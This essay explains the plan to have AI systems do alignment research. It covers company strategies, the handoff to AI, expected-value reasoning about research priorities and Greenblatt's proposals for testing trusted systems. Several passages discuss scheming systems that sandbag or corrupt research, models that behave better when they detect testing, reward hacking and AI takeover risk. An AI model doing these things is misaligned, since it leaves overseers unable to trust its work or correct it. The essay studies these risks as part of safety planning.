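# Hedging alignment research priorities against the failure of AI-assisted alignment

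## The plan to have AI systems do alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when no one can check them. The problem arises because developers shape a large model's behaviour through training rather than writing it out as rules. They train the model on an enormous body of text and then correct it with feedback. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kind more common. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but when they can't, training favours whatever looks good to them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the strategy of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a system whose human overseers can't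 find the errors in its confident answers, even though the system knows the answers are wrong.

Much of the field looks like ordinary experimental science. A team might deliberately train a model to misbehave and test whether its methods detect the misbehavior, or trace which internal computations lead to a given answer. Experiments can't settle other questions, such as how far a safety result on today's models applies to far more capable ones. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls work on such questions conceptual research, which people judge mainly by thinking about it because neither experiment nor formal proof can settle it. He compares it to philosophy and futurism, where he thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement than in the sciences.

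AI companies and many safety researchers expect AI systems to do much or most of the research needed to align their more capable successors. Using AI systems this way is called AI-assisted alignment. It may fail, so people working on alignment today have to decide how much to rely on it.

### Why human researchers may not be enough

Carlsmith thinks that learning how to safely build superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) may take a great deal of difficult work, and that people may have to finish it quickly. This is because once AI systems can do AI research, better systems will help build even better ones faster. If safety work still depends on humans, who are scarce and slow compared with software that runs in many copies, they will probably run out of time.

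Shah and colleagues account for the same possibility in DeepMind's strategy. They find it plausible that developers will have powerful AI by 2030, and that automated research could then set off a runaway acceleration, leaving "very little calendar time" to notice and react to new problems. AI systems already do some of this work. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models write more than 80% of the code it merges, though people are still better at choosing which problems to work on.

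The argument depends on how much alignment work there is and how long people have to do it. Carlsmith lists several conditions under which AI systems might not be needed to do the research. The problem might be easy enough for a small amount of human labour, AI progress might be slow, or governments and companies might hold a pause for years. AI systems might also help scientists emulate human brains on computers, which would supply fast labour that already has human values. He thinks it unwise to rely on any of these. This is a judgement, and nobody has a good measure of how much alignment work remains, but a planner who shares even part of his worry has a reason to look for labour that is faster than people.

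### Where the plan came from

In a March 2022 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment. In business, the phrase means a first version that is just good enough to use. Leike meant an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones.

He argued that such a system would not have to outdo the best human experts, because software works faster and can try many things in parallel. Judging an idea is also often easier than having one, so people might pick the best of a hundred or even a million machine-made proposals. The field had more promising projects than researchers to pursue them, and automation would let an organisation make progress on alignment by buying more computing power.

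Leike also saw a drawback. Day-to-day alignment research resembles AI research in general, so by the time a system contributes much to alignment, similar systems may already be automating the rest of AI development. He expected that automation to come anyway, and concluded that work on an alignment MVP (minimum viable product) would not change the overall pace. That is a reply to the objection that the plan speeds up AI, but help with alignment could still arrive too late to be useful.

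OpenAI adopted the idea as a company programme in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The company pledged computing power and gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it at very large scale. It would train this system using other AI systems that help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone. It would also search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal computations, and train misaligned models on purpose to confirm that its methods caught them. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the team hoped its findings would let others "plan appropriately" if it could not reach a very high level of confidence.

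Carlsmith later gave a more careful argument for this route. He compares two ways for humans to reach an aligned superintelligence. They could do all the research themselves, or they could first build an alignment MVP, which he defines as AI labour that safely does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts, and continue with its help. Building the MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if humans could succeed alone, they could also succeed by way of an MVP. An MVP may also be the most they can build alone. He adds that everyone expects automated researchers to do much of the capabilities work on superintelligence too.

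This seems right as a claim about what is possible in principle, but a developer might not have time for the intermediate step, or might be unable to tell a real MVP from a system that merely produces convincing papers.

### What the companies say now

OpenAI's stated target has become broader since 2023. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, working under human supervision on deep learning as well as alignment. By its own measurements, it has already reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the preceding six months, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

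Automated AI research is relevant to alignment because "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." The same system can equally do capabilities research, so the tool meant to help alignment keep up with capabilities also speeds up capabilities. OpenAI concedes that it cannot assume alignment progress will keep pace, and that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors.

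Anthropic is more explicit about alignment research. In August 2026 it wrote that automating this research becomes increasingly important as AI begins to build itself, and that once Claude surpasses the best human alignment researchers, the company "might" want it to align its stronger successors directly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published that April, reported success on one narrow problem but warned against taking it as a sign that frontier models are now general-purpose alignment scientists. The problem had a single objective score to optimize, which most alignment problems lack.

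Anthropic is openly unsure about the further future. If models build their successors without people, they might find solutions that humans have not, or be wise enough to stop if they find none. But the rare misbehaviour of today's models might also compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

DeepMind's plan appears the most reserved about automating alignment research, but for superintelligence it relies on AI labour about as heavily as its competitors' plans do. Shah and colleagues contrast their approach with OpenAI's, saying they want to automate alignment research where feasible to accelerate it, but not as their primary aim. They nevertheless expect that automated researchers may already have made human ones obsolete by the time of superintelligence. A key part of safety would then be what they call bootstrapping, in which AI systems that people have already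 aligned design the next ones and align them better than humans would.

That strategy is still current. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) call the 2025 paper the best place to read their team's overall vision. They also report that the team now works on the everyday alignment problems of Gemini, Google's main model family, which it used to avoid as poor analogies for future risks. It does so partly in case near-future Gemini models drive AI research themselves.

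Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2024, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interview podcast, that all three companies plan to give AI systems a growing role in their safety work as the systems improve. She said that people slow the research down if they check everything, but that if they stop checking, the research runs at full speed and the AI systems gain the power to take over.

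### An alignment MVP is not yet a handoff

Cotra's difficulty concerns how much of the checking people still do, which is separate from how good the AI's research is. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes an alignment MVP from a handoff, which is the point at which AI systems run the work and humans no longer play a meaningful part in assuring its safety and quality. Some writers call a handoff "deferring to AIs".

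A company might run a thousand copies of a model that designs tests for deception better than any human specialist. Each week, forty people read the reports, rerun a sample of the experiments, and halt any line of work whose results do not hold up. The company has an alignment MVP but has not made a handoff, because a person can still catch a bad result and stop it. If a year later the reports are too numerous and too strange for the forty to follow, and they approve every one, the handoff has taken place, even if the model is no more skilled than before and nobody has announced a change of policy.

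Carlsmith thinks human checks could stay useful even for research systems well above human level, and that the work need not wait for them. People could evaluate results as they come in and intervene only if they find a problem. A handoff could also happen without an MVP, if a company in a hurry stopped checking systems that do not yet match the best human researchers.

The difference affects how much alignment a developer needs. Shah and colleagues want to train models to be aligned and, in case that fails, to surround them with monitoring and limits on access, which researchers often call AI control. They hold that bootstrapping is possible only if the training succeeds, because an aligned model will "try its best" when it aligns the next one. Monitoring and access limits may prevent a misaligned model from doing severe harm, but its research may still be poor, and sabotage is hard to spot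 in work that is new to everyone.

### How the plan could fail

Help from AI systems may come too late if they become good enough at alignment research only when AI-driven progress has left little time to use them. It may be unreliable if the systems produce research that looks sound but is not. It may also be under-resourced if a developer has systems that could do the work well but does not give them enough computing power, staff or time.

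*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do experimental alignment work and build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for each new generation of agents. It concludes that errors in this process could persuade researchers that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent attempts sabotage. Developers cannot test a doubtful system by releasing it where it could do serious harm, so researchers have to study stand-ins for the behaviour they care about. Mistakes in this research are likely to be harder to find when AI agents do it than when humans do.

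A different cause is scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from its overseers to gain power later. A scheming system could corrupt its alignment research or sandbag, meaning hold back good research that it is able to do. Either would require stricter checks than honest mistakes do, since a schemer would put flaws where reviewers are least likely to look. Carlsmith sees some hope that scheming will not arise in the systems developers want to use, or that developers can detect and prevent it. Failing that, developers could try to extract safe, expert-level research from scheming systems, a prospect he finds quite scary.

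### The decision for researchers

A researcher who begins an alignment project in October 2026 with three years of funding has about seventeen months until OpenAI's target date. She could spend the three years preparing for the handoff, for instance by developing ways to tell whether research by AI systems is any good. If the plan works, that preparation improves all the work those systems go on to do, whereas they might have solved in an afternoon a problem that she solves herself.

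An alignment researcher could instead do work that would matter if the plan fails, such as developing safety methods that people can apply without trustworthy AI help, or gathering evidence of danger strong enough to make developers slow down. If AI assistance comes late, cannot be trusted, or never gets the computing power it needs, the work these researchers have finished by then may be most of what a developer has to use. Some projects would be useful either way, but she has to choose among the rest before anyone knows how good the AI help will be.

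## How to value research when the future is uncertain

A researcher choosing between these projects does not have to guess which future she will get. She can list the main ways things could go, estimate how likely each one is and how much a project would help there, and compare projects by their weighted average. This is an ordinary expected-value calculation. Each "world" on her list is one way the future could go, described by whether AI assistance with alignment is timely, reliable and well resourced. The worlds must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. Then

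V = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + pₙgₙ

where V is the value of one more unit of work, such as a year of one person's time. Each p is the probability of a world, and each g is the amount by which the extra unit raises the chance of a good outcome in that world. As long as the work does not change how likely the worlds are, V is exactly the rise in the overall chance of a good outcome.

Researchers call the gain g "leverage." It depends on what other people would do anyway. An important problem can offer almost no leverage if others will solve it or if nobody can.

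### Probability and leverage are separate

In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord recommends planning for a wide range of dates for transformative AI instead of a single date. On his forecast, a book project has a one-in-five chance of appearing too late to matter, which leaves 80% of its expected value. That figure is correct only if a book finished in time would do as much good in scenarios where transformative AI arrives early as in those where it arrives later. If work counted three times as much in the early scenarios, missing them would reduce the book's expected value by 43%.

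Some people think leverage does vary that much. In *Timelines to what?*, a June 2026 post on the Substack of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, Levin starts from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will be made: 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Levin then triples the weight of the years before 2029, because fewer people will be working on the problem if it comes soon and it is clearer which companies and techniques to target. He divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. Rescaled to total 100%, the shares become about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

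Levin applies this to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make her 40% more effective each year until 2036. With the original shares, she gives up 15% and gains 40% of the next 45%, or 18%, so the degree is worth it. With the adjusted shares, she gives up 44% to gain about 17%, so the degree is no longer worth it, even though no forecast of any date has changed. Levin warns that his multipliers may be totally wrong, since he adapted them from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question.

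Leverage also depends on who is doing the work. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. For reducing the risk of an AI takeover, experienced researchers who can start today probably have the most leverage in the 2027 world. Funders probably have more in the 2035 world, because new organisations and newly trained researchers need time before they can use large sums well. So two people who agree on every probability could still be right to make different choices.

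### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works. Suppose there is one success world, in which AI assistance meets all three conditions, and three failure worlds, in which it is late, unreliable or under-resourced. A researcher can spend one unit of work on preparing for the handoff or on independent human research, which is alignment research that people can finish and use without trustworthy AI help. The table shows the gain from the first unit of each, in percentage points.

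| World | Probability | Handoff preparation | Independent human research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 40% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Late | 20% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Unreliable | 25% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Under-resourced | 15% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | 100% | 1.01 | 0.595 |

Preparing to hand alignment research over to AI systems is worth most if those systems arrive in time to benefit from it, while independent research is worth most if they don't. Preparation also helps if the AI systems' research is unreliable, because some of the methods for checking it still catch bad results. If resources are scarce, preparation helps a small budget achieve more.

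The total for handoff preparation is 0.80 + 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.09 = 1.01 percentage points. For independent research it is 0.12 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.075 = 0.595 percentage points. Handoff preparation has the higher total even though the plan it serves has a 60% chance of failing. Someone who considered only whether the plan was more likely to fail than to succeed would have chosen independent research.

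The order does depend on the probabilities. Let s be the probability of the success world, and let the three failure worlds keep their proportions of 20 to 25 to 15. Averaged over the failure worlds, handoff preparation adds 0.35 points and independent research about 0.79. The two projects are then equally valuable when

2.0s + 0.35(1 − s) = 0.3s + 0.79(1 − s)

which gives s of about 21%. Below that, independent research is the better use of the first unit.

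The leverage estimates matter just as much. If the success world keeps its 40% probability but handoff preparation adds less than about 0.96 points there, instead of 2.0, independent research is again the better choice. An error of slightly more than a factor of two in that one guess would therefore reverse the ranking.

The probability of the success world is easy to overestimate because three conditions have to hold at once. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* makes this point about Google's 2025 safety plan, listing eight conditions that must all hold. Even if each one probably holds, they are much less likely to all hold. In the example, three independent conditions with a 74% chance each would all hold only about 40% of the time. The real conditions are probably not independent, since slower AI progress would leave more time both to use AI help and to test it. All three would then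 be more likely to hold together than if they were independent.

These gains are for the first unit of each kind of work. Later units usually add less, so the totals do not show that a whole field should work only on preparing for a handoff.

### The S-shaped success curve

A project's leverage depends partly on how likely success already is. A common assumption is that the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The chance stays close to zero while the project is far from good enough, climbs steeply in the middle and flattens out near 100%.

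It helps to describe progress along this curve in odds. A chance of success p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 95% is 19 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds. If x is the log-odds, then

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and the slope of the curve at any point is p(1 − p). A small fixed step in log-odds therefore raises the chance of success by about p(1 − p) times the size of the step. The slope is 0.25 at 50%, and 0.0475 at both 5% and 95%, so the same step is worth about five times more in the middle than near either end. For instance, a project that improves the odds by a tenth raises a 50% chance to about 52.4%. The same improvement takes 5% only to about 5.5%, and 95% to about 95.4%.

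Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the lower end in his 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. A company is building drones that buy and sell goods on their own, and its leader does not take security seriously. An investor hopes that good advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. A security expert answers that the odds are more like a million to one against, and that advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, a gain of only about 0.0004 percentage points. A project with a 15% chance is on a steeper part of the curve, so the same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise its chance to about 47%.

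One reason to expect such a curve is that success may depend on passing a threshold. Suppose alignment works only if the research is good enough, and nobody knows beforehand how good it will be. If that uncertainty follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, then each unit of expected quality adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, wherever the threshold lies. An optimist and a pessimist could then agree on how much a new method changes the log-odds but disagree on how many percentage points it changes the probability of success.

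Anyone who measures progress in log-odds would still have to convert back to percentages before comparing possible worlds. Going from a 1% to a 2% chance of a good outcome is a bigger step in log-odds than going from 50% to 60%, but if the two worlds are equally likely, it adds only a tenth as much to the overall chance. Research also may not follow a smooth logistic curve. The chance could stay near zero for years because one idea is missing, then jump when someone finds it.

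The curve can change the answer in the worked example. Suppose the figures for the success world assumed a 50% chance of a good outcome before the extra work. If the chance were already 95%, the same steps in log-odds would add only 0.38 points for handoff preparation and about 0.06 for independent research. The totals would become roughly 0.36 for handoff preparation and 0.50 for independent research, so independent research would have the higher total. People use the curve to argue for working on different worlds, depending on where on the curve they place each world. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, links it to "playing to your outs", in which someone who thinks disaster is very likely works on the worlds where success is still within reach.

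### Hedges, insurance and robust work

A hedge is work chosen because it pays off if the main plan fails, even if it adds less when the plan succeeds. Independent research is a hedge in the example. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* explains that a plan requiring A, B and C is fragile, while a plan that needs only one of them can still work if the other two fail. A hedge gives developers another route if one of the conditions fails.

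Such work helps only by making a good outcome more likely. A percentage point added to the overall chance is worth the same whichever world it comes from, so a hedge should get no extra credit for being cautious. In the example, moving the first unit from handoff preparation to independent research "to be safe" would lower the overall chance of a good outcome by about 0.4 points. This work differs from insurance, which people sometimes compare it to. Fire insurance doesn't prevent fires, but it pays the homeowner after one. Most people pay more in premiums than they can expect to get back, which is reasonable because losing a house would hurt them far more than the premiums do. Alignment research pays nobody after a catastrophe, so the same reasoning doesn't justify accepting a lower overall chance of a good outcome.

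Robust work keeps much of its value across most of the worlds. A third project that added 0.7 points in all four would have a probability-weighted total of 0.7 whatever the probabilities, which would appeal to someone who distrusts her own forecasts. But handoff preparation would still beat it at the original probabilities. If the failure worlds keep their relative probabilities, the robust project is the best of the three only when the success world's probability is between about 19% and 21%. A robust project is worth choosing only if it gives up little value in the worlds that strongly favour a specialised one.

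An alignment agenda that needs twenty years of human work may be useful even if AI systems will be doing the research in three. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post from April 2025, argues that people could give even a badly incomplete agenda to those systems to continue. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. If the AI systems came later than expected, people would have got further with the agenda. This works only if the systems are good enough to continue the research and someone can tell whether they have continued it well.

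The timeline a researcher plans for can also affect how useful her work is if that timeline turns out to be wrong. One commenter on Ord's essay expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if timelines turn out to be long, but thinks work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones. Forethought supports the first claim by arguing that urgent work builds up a community of researchers who can turn to other problems later. It adds that putting off all long-term work has drawbacks. Both sources offer judgements about how research fields develop, without data on how much past work carried over.

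### What the formula leaves out

Possible worlds can overlap. AI help could arrive a little late, be reliable for experiments but poor at conceptual research, or be both late and short of computing power. A finer list of worlds deals with some of this but requires guessing more numbers. Combined failures are harder to handle, because solving one problem may achieve nothing while another remains. For example, better tests for AI research are of little use to a developer who has no time to run them. Forethought therefore recommends asking how likely people are to solve the other problems that must be solved before one's own progress counts.

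Some work changes which world comes about. Clear evidence of danger might persuade developers to slow down, which could turn a late world into a success world. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 60% in the success world and 20% in the late one. Work that shifts one percentage point of probability from late to success then adds 0.4 percentage points to the overall chance, even if it doesn't improve the chance within any world. That is about two thirds of the total for independent research in the example. Another commenter on Ord's essay thinks the field neglects this effect, putting relatively too much effort into solving alignment and too little into lengthening timelines. To include it, a researcher has to add a second sum to the formula, multiplying each change in a world's probability by the chance of a good outcome there.

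The formula also treats all good outcomes as equally good. Forethought's two authors instead multiply the reduction in takeover risk by how good they expect the future to be without a takeover. They estimated this separately, and both rated the future highest in the 2035 world, 29% and 54% above the 2027 world. By those estimates, reducing the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world does as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. But they described many of their inputs as guesses, and said they might easily have ranked the 2027 world first on a different day.

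Nobody can measure the gains directly either, because that would require rerunning history with and without a research project. A researcher can still work out how wrong a guess would have to be to change her choice. In the worked example, if two colleagues put the probability of the success world at 30% and 60% but accept the other figures, they can choose the first project without settling their disagreement, because both estimates are well above the 21% threshold. They would do better to spend the time on whether handoff preparation adds two points in the success world or only one.

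## What preparing for a handoff involves

Whether handoff preparation adds two points or one depends on what people do to prepare. The work consists of getting more safety research out of AI systems while humans still direct them, and making the systems trustworthy enough that humans can stop directing them.

### Automating pipelines and automating research

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, distinguishes pipeline automation from research automation. Pipeline automation means having AI systems carry out a procedure that people have already designed, while research automation means having them do the research itself, including coming up with ideas. Hobbhahn thought the models of 2025 could already run many safety pipelines, but he was much more sceptical that they could do research on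 their own.

Hobbhahn's main example of a pipeline is one that produces evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers already use language models to write simple question-and-answer tests. Next, AI systems would build complicated environments in which a model has to act over many steps, and people would give those systems more expert knowledge through examples, documents and further training. Eventually, a large group of agents might maintain a million such scenarios around the clock while people decide which dangers to test for. Hobbhahn thinks building evaluations is narrower and easier to formalise than AI research in general, so specialised systems might manage it at least one model generation before AI can automate AI development.

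Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find inputs that make it misbehave, could also be done this way, with thousands of agents probing one model in parallel. Parts of interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, could be too. Once people have settled the conceptual question, much of the remaining work is repetitive, such as labelling each internal feature by the inputs that activate it and checking how often the label is wrong. He expects pipelines to make less difference in fields that aim to produce insight, such as the science of how deep learning works.

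Ideally, a developer would plug each new model into these pipelines on the day it is finished and immediately get better safety work, much as coding tools improve when a stronger model comes out. The order in which developers build the pipelines also matters. For example, a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than usual, so developers need a way to measure that awareness before they rely on tests of its alignment.

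Hobbhahn expects research automation to arrive in stages. At first, AI systems can manage well-defined half-hour projects, but their own ideas are mostly useless. They then manage four-hour projects, and later loosely defined projects of a working day or more. In the last stage, they work for months and have ideas as good as a top researcher's. OpenAI's "research intern" does not fully match any one stage, because its longest tasks would take a person days but are still well defined.

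As the systems improve, human researchers will spend less time running experiments and more time directing the work. Hobbhahn would prepare for this by developing measures that help people choose among thousands of AI-generated proposals they have little time to read. Those measures have to stay reliable when systems learn to score well without doing good work, and possibly when they do so on purpose. He would also have researchers write up well-defined projects in advance, especially ones in which many experiments can run at once, and look for methods that reliably yield more safety for more computing power, so that a developer with a billion dollars' worth of it would know how to use it.

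Hobbhahn expects AI systems as good as top human researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. The preparation is valuable because it gives a head start of a few months or years, during which each system can help make the next one safer. If capabilities rose quickly from today's level to that of a top researcher, the pipelines would have little time to be useful.

### What the first trusted systems would need

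Ryan Greenblatt describes the handoff itself in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from misaligned AI. In his account, AI systems do virtually all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, deal with outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions.

He writes mainly for a developer in a hurry. He thinks a rushed handoff is hugely risky and getting more time would be far better, but that a rushed handoff is probably the best option left if nobody can get more time. For most of the essay, he also assumes that the systems are not scheming and that nothing else makes their test results badly misleading. These assumptions leave out much of the problem, since he says avoiding scheming is a large fraction of the difficulty.

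Greenblatt would hand the work over to systems roughly as able as top human experts and only slightly above the minimum the job requires. More capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. They would work faster, but he thinks the extra speed would help little, because expert-level systems might already run more than 30 times as fast as people. The slow part is the months humans need beforehand to make the handoff safe. If the first trusted systems favor handing over to a smarter successor, they can study that option at their own speed.

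Greenblatt doesn't expect AI to lack general ability. Companies already have commercial reasons to build models that follow instructions on short, checkable tasks and that automate AI research. They have weaker reasons to build models that are good at conceptual research, anticipating safety problems, or making strategic decisions when feedback is poor. He wants preparation to speed up the development of these abilities relative to more dangerous ones. If they lag behind, a developer has to wait for AI that is stronger in every respect before handing over safety work, and that AI is more likely to be misaligned.

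A handoff might require AI systems that learn from scarce data as efficiently as the best human experts. Because such systems could train on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, they might quickly become superhuman. Greenblatt guesses that a handoff doesn't require this efficiency, but he isn't confident, and he says the possibility that it does makes the whole strategy less attractive.

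For alignment, Greenblatt's baseline is that the result should be as acceptable as if a diverse group of relatively virtuous safety researchers had done the work. The systems should be corrigible, meaning they let people modify them or shut them down through an official channel. They must not seek power for themselves. They also have to make a real effort on open-ended tasks whose results nobody can check, and keep doing so throughout a very large project. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies working at perhaps 50 times human speed for months, which amounts to a decade or two of human time. Over that time, the copies might reinforce one another's mistakes, or their aims might drift.

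He thinks most of the difficulty lies in getting systems that safely match top experts for any reasonable period, such as a month. Extending that period to a decade should be easier, partly because the systems can work on the problem themselves.

Greenblatt thinks human-level judgement is probably good enough, even though top experts disagree sharply about alignment. He would expect the judgement of any of several thoughtful researchers with widely differing views to suffice, though poor choices within that range might make the work perhaps five times slower. Anyone who relies on human researchers instead faces the same problem.

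### Testing and improving them

Greenblatt would judge the systems mainly through behavioural tests, in which developers give a system a task and look at what it does. Some tests would use a field that people understand better than alignment. For example, developers could keep string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether the model can work them out. They could also ask a model to reproduce or improve on unpublished research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk both hold unpublished work that may resemble the tasks that are hardest to check.

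He would also have the systems do real safety research, answer narrow exam-style questions, and face honey pots, which are situations where they could easily gain something by misbehaving. Tests that need few resources would guide everyday changes, and more resource-intensive tests would occasionally check that the simpler ones were still informative.

All these tests involve work that someone can check, but the trusted systems will also do a lot of work that nobody can. Greenblatt therefore suggests training versions of a model under weaker or stronger supervision and on shorter or longer tasks, then measuring how each behaves on tasks harder than those its overseers checked. If behaviour hardly depends on the quality of supervision, there is some reason to expect it to stay the same on work that nobody can check. If it quickly gets worse as supervision weakens, the developer has a warning.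 He would like the results to be as regular as the graphs relating a model's performance to its size, but doesn't expect them to be that clean.

He is less worried about length, because a developer can run a trial lasting a fifth as long as the real project. If the systems will work for five months at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial covers about four years of human work. Reading the output is harder, because people might need many months or even years to judge a conceptual project of that size, and nobody knows how much AI help could shorten this.

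Developers improve the systems by changing the training, rerunning the tests and keeping the changes that help. If they do this many times with the same tests, they may end up with systems that do well only on those tests. Greenblatt would therefore hold back some tests that differ from the rest, and prefer methods that researchers have an independent reason to expect to work. Training can also produce unintended goals even when the feedback is accurate. For example, a system that often did well when it had more options open might come to seek options for their own sake. He points out that, in ordinary use as well as in training, recent frontier models already show something like reward hacking, in which a model gets high marks in ways its designers did not intend.

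Greenblatt expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if a developer has only a few months for it. A few years would make it far easier. The testing depends on people's taste and labour, which AI systems can't speed up much until they are nearly trustworthy enough to hand over to. The researcher with three years of funding could start building such tests now, and Greenblatt says this kind of early empirical work would help.

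### The basin of good deference

The first trusted systems don't have to be perfect if they can improve their successors. Greenblatt says systems are in the "basin of good deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the systems they create are even more so. He compares this to an older idea, the basin of corrigibility, in which a system that accepts correction helps people make it more willing to accept correction. Good intentions alone would not be enough, because a system with poor judgement could still build something it can't align.

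A hypothetical example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a system has ten serious flaws and passes on only four to its successor, but the successor's greater ability brings four new ones. The successor then has eight. A system that starts with thirty flaws might have such poor judgement that it passes on twenty-seven. With four new ones, its successor has thirty-one and is even worse at finding them. In this example, the edge of the basin lies somewhere between ten and thirty flaws.

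People could help the systems reach it. For example, if the systems were trustworthy in everything except strategy, humans could keep making the strategic decisions until a later generation of systems could take them over.

Staying in the basin takes work beyond what it takes to make the systems more capable. Greenblatt calls the ratio of this extra work to the work spent on capabilities the "deference-goodness tax". It could be close to zero if researchers found alignment methods that kept working as systems improved, but it could also exceed 1,000%. He expects it to become small eventually, partly because AI systems would make thinking abundant, and he thinks this work benefits more from extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, than capabilities research does.

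The size of the tax determines how much lead time the systems need. As a simplification, suppose that a careless competitor would take T months to get from the ability level of the first trusted systems to a level high enough to stabilise the situation. The trusted systems do the same capabilities work at the same speed and also pay a tax of t, so they take tT months longer. If they can gain B months by slowing competitors down, for example through agreements or new regulation, the lead they need at the handoff is

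L = tT − B

If T is two months and the tax is 50%, a one-month lead is enough even if the AIs gain no time. If the tax is 200%, they need a four-month lead, so a developer with a one-month lead is relying on them to gain the other three months. They could gain that time gradually, as long as they slowed the competitor down before it reached that level, which it would otherwise do three months after the handoff.

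Greenblatt currently thinks that, given a good start, the systems would have a "pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month. This estimate assumes the good start, so it leaves out the chance that the first systems are scheming, lack the necessary judgement or fall outside the basin. It also assumes that the tax is low or that the systems gain time. No company has yet made such a handoff, so the estimate isn't based on a track record.

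If he is right, most of the opportunity to improve the outcome comes before the handoff. If a bad start always ends in disaster, each percentage point added to the chance of a good start adds about 0.9 points to the chance of a good outcome. Perfecting everything afterwards could add at most 10 points, even if a good start were certain.

### The AI 2040 alignment roadmap

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have also written an alignment roadmap that sets out how a company might schedule this work. It accompanies AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. The roadmap is for a less favorable situation called Plan C, in which a responsible company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months and its management will accept sacrifices such as slowing down for several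 months. Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft.

| Phase | Ends when | Alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | AI systems make AI research labour more than three times as productive, or can do nearly all of a senior research engineer's job | Research led by people, with limited AI help |
| Mitigation and elicitation | The company pauses | Getting useful safety research out of AI systems and studying scheming |
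| Pause | The company hands off | Making the systems trustworthy, using up most of the lead |
| After the handoff | No fixed end | AI systems align their successors and deal with competitors |

Elicitation means getting a system to apply abilities it already has. For example, a model may be able to find the flaw in an argument but write a polite summary instead because training rewarded such summaries.

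By default, the company would pause at a level that the roadmap labels "Min-H", for minimum handoff. Systems at this level would have enough general ability to take over from people if they were also aligned and a few of their narrow skills were improved. They don't have to be aligned when the pause begins, because the company would use the pause to align them. If it paused earlier, it would have less capable AI help with that work. Pausing later would probably add risk without much more progress, because people would still have to understand the research before relying on it. A company with an unusually large lead could pause sooner.

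How dangerous AI is at that point depends on which abilities arrive last. If AI systems remain bad at conceptual research, they may already be speeding up AI development enormously by the time they can manage safety work. Better conceptual research by AI would let the company pause, and hand off, with weaker systems. The roadmap suggests several ways to measure this ability. A developer could give a model only what people knew in 2005, ask it for strategic ideas about AI, and check whether they look sensible in hindsight. The developer could also ask a model to design a rocket without testing it, then build the rocket and see if it works. Training on tasks like these might produce reasoning skills that carry over to alignment. It could also speed up AI capabilities in general, so Greenblatt and Larsen say people should pursue it only with care.

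In one of his estimates for the roadmap, Greenblatt assumes that when AI labour speeds up AI research by a factor of s, it speeds up safety research by s⁰·⁶. As s rises from 3 to 15, the speed-up for safety research grows only from about 1.9 to 5.1, which fits his guess that it averages about 3 over this period. By the end of the period, AI labour would speed up AI research about three times as much as safety research. The exponent is a guess, but it gives a sense of how much safety research could gain from better elicitation.

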